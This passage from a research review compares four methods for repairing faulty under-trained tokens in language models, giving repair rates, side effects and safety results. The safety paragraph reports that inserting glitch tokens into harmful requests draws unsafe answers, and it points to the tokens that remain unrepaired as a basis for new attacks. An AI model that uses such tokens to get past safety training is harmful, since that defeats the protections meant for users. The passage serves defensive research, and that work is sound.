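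*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the network unchanged and replaces each faulty token with other tokens that spell the same text. The method searches for a replacement that passes a series of tests, using only tokens that work by themselves. The researchers compared all four repairs on ten models. They also asked five of the models to answer questions about names containing faulty tokens, copy text that contained them and complete code.

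| Repair | What it changes | Faulty tokens fixed | Accuracy on the practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.2% |
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.6% | 46.8% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.4% | 51.9% |
| GlitchCleaner | Added branches in later layers | 70.7% | 57.9% |
| GlitchPatch | The choice of tokens | 85.1% | 67.8% |

GlitchCleaner and GlitchProber did worse here than in earlier tests, where Fan and colleagues reported repair rates of 86.9% and 50.1%. The models and tests differed, and the new figures come from the team behind GlitchPatch, a rival method. That team's lead authors also worked on GlitchEdit and on GlitchQuiz, which supplied the tests for the repair rates, so the comparison is not an independent check of GlitchEdit. GlitchPatch also improved results on the practical tasks by less than one would expect from its repair rate.

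Splitting the faulty tokens into single characters, which are common in training, fixed only 48 to 54% of them on three models. If untrained vectors were the only problem, this should have fixed nearly all of them. Some of the remaining tokens may fail for other reasons, or the models may be bad at reading text one character at a time.

A repair in the right place can still do damage if it is too broad. Changing Qwen3.8-27B's tokenizer so that it could no longer form the faulty tokens fixed 40.7% of them, but 6.5% of normal tokens stopped working and the total number of faults rose. Normal tokens can break because the tokenizer builds some of them from faulty ones. For example, it must form the faulty "rastructure" before it can form "Infrastructure". GlitchPatch avoids this by replacing a faulty token only where it appears in the final input.

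Safety results also depend on the test. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* reports that GlitchEdit cut unsafe outputs from 96.4% to 2.9%. In the *GlitchPatch* experiments, which inserted faulty tokens into harmful requests, unrepaired models gave unsafe answers 23.4% of the time. GlitchPatch lowered this to 6.1%, while the three older repairs, including GlitchEdit, left it between 8.8% and 21.2%. None of these tests included a new attack developed against a repaired model. Such an attack could start with the 3,681 tokens in Qwen3.8-27B that still fail after GlitchPatch, 1,473 of which cannot be spelled with other tokens that work.

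### What makes these faults easier

In both cases, the correct answer is easy to define. A token is either first in the input or it isn't, and the tokenizer records what text each token stands for. Researchers can therefore label any input without an expert, which they cannot do for a chess fortress or a disguised harmful request.

The faults also have known locations. An under-trained token has its own embedding, and a false sink depends on one or two neurons in an early layer. A repair can target that embedding or those neurons and leave most of the network unchanged. The concepts of harm and authorship involve many layers, so changing how a model handles them is more likely to affect other behaviour.

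Finally, a vocabulary is small enough to test in full. The ten models in the *GlitchPatch* study have between 32,000 and 262,000 tokens each, and building the list of replacements takes at most about two hours on eight GPUs. By contrast, nobody could list every ring in Go or every wording of a prompt injection. But combinations of tokens also matter. GlitchPatch fixed 87.5% of Qwen3.8-27B's faulty tokens when its search accounted for how neighbouring pieces work together, and 81.7% when it did not. That model's vocabulary allows more than 60 billion ordered pairs, too many to test one by one.
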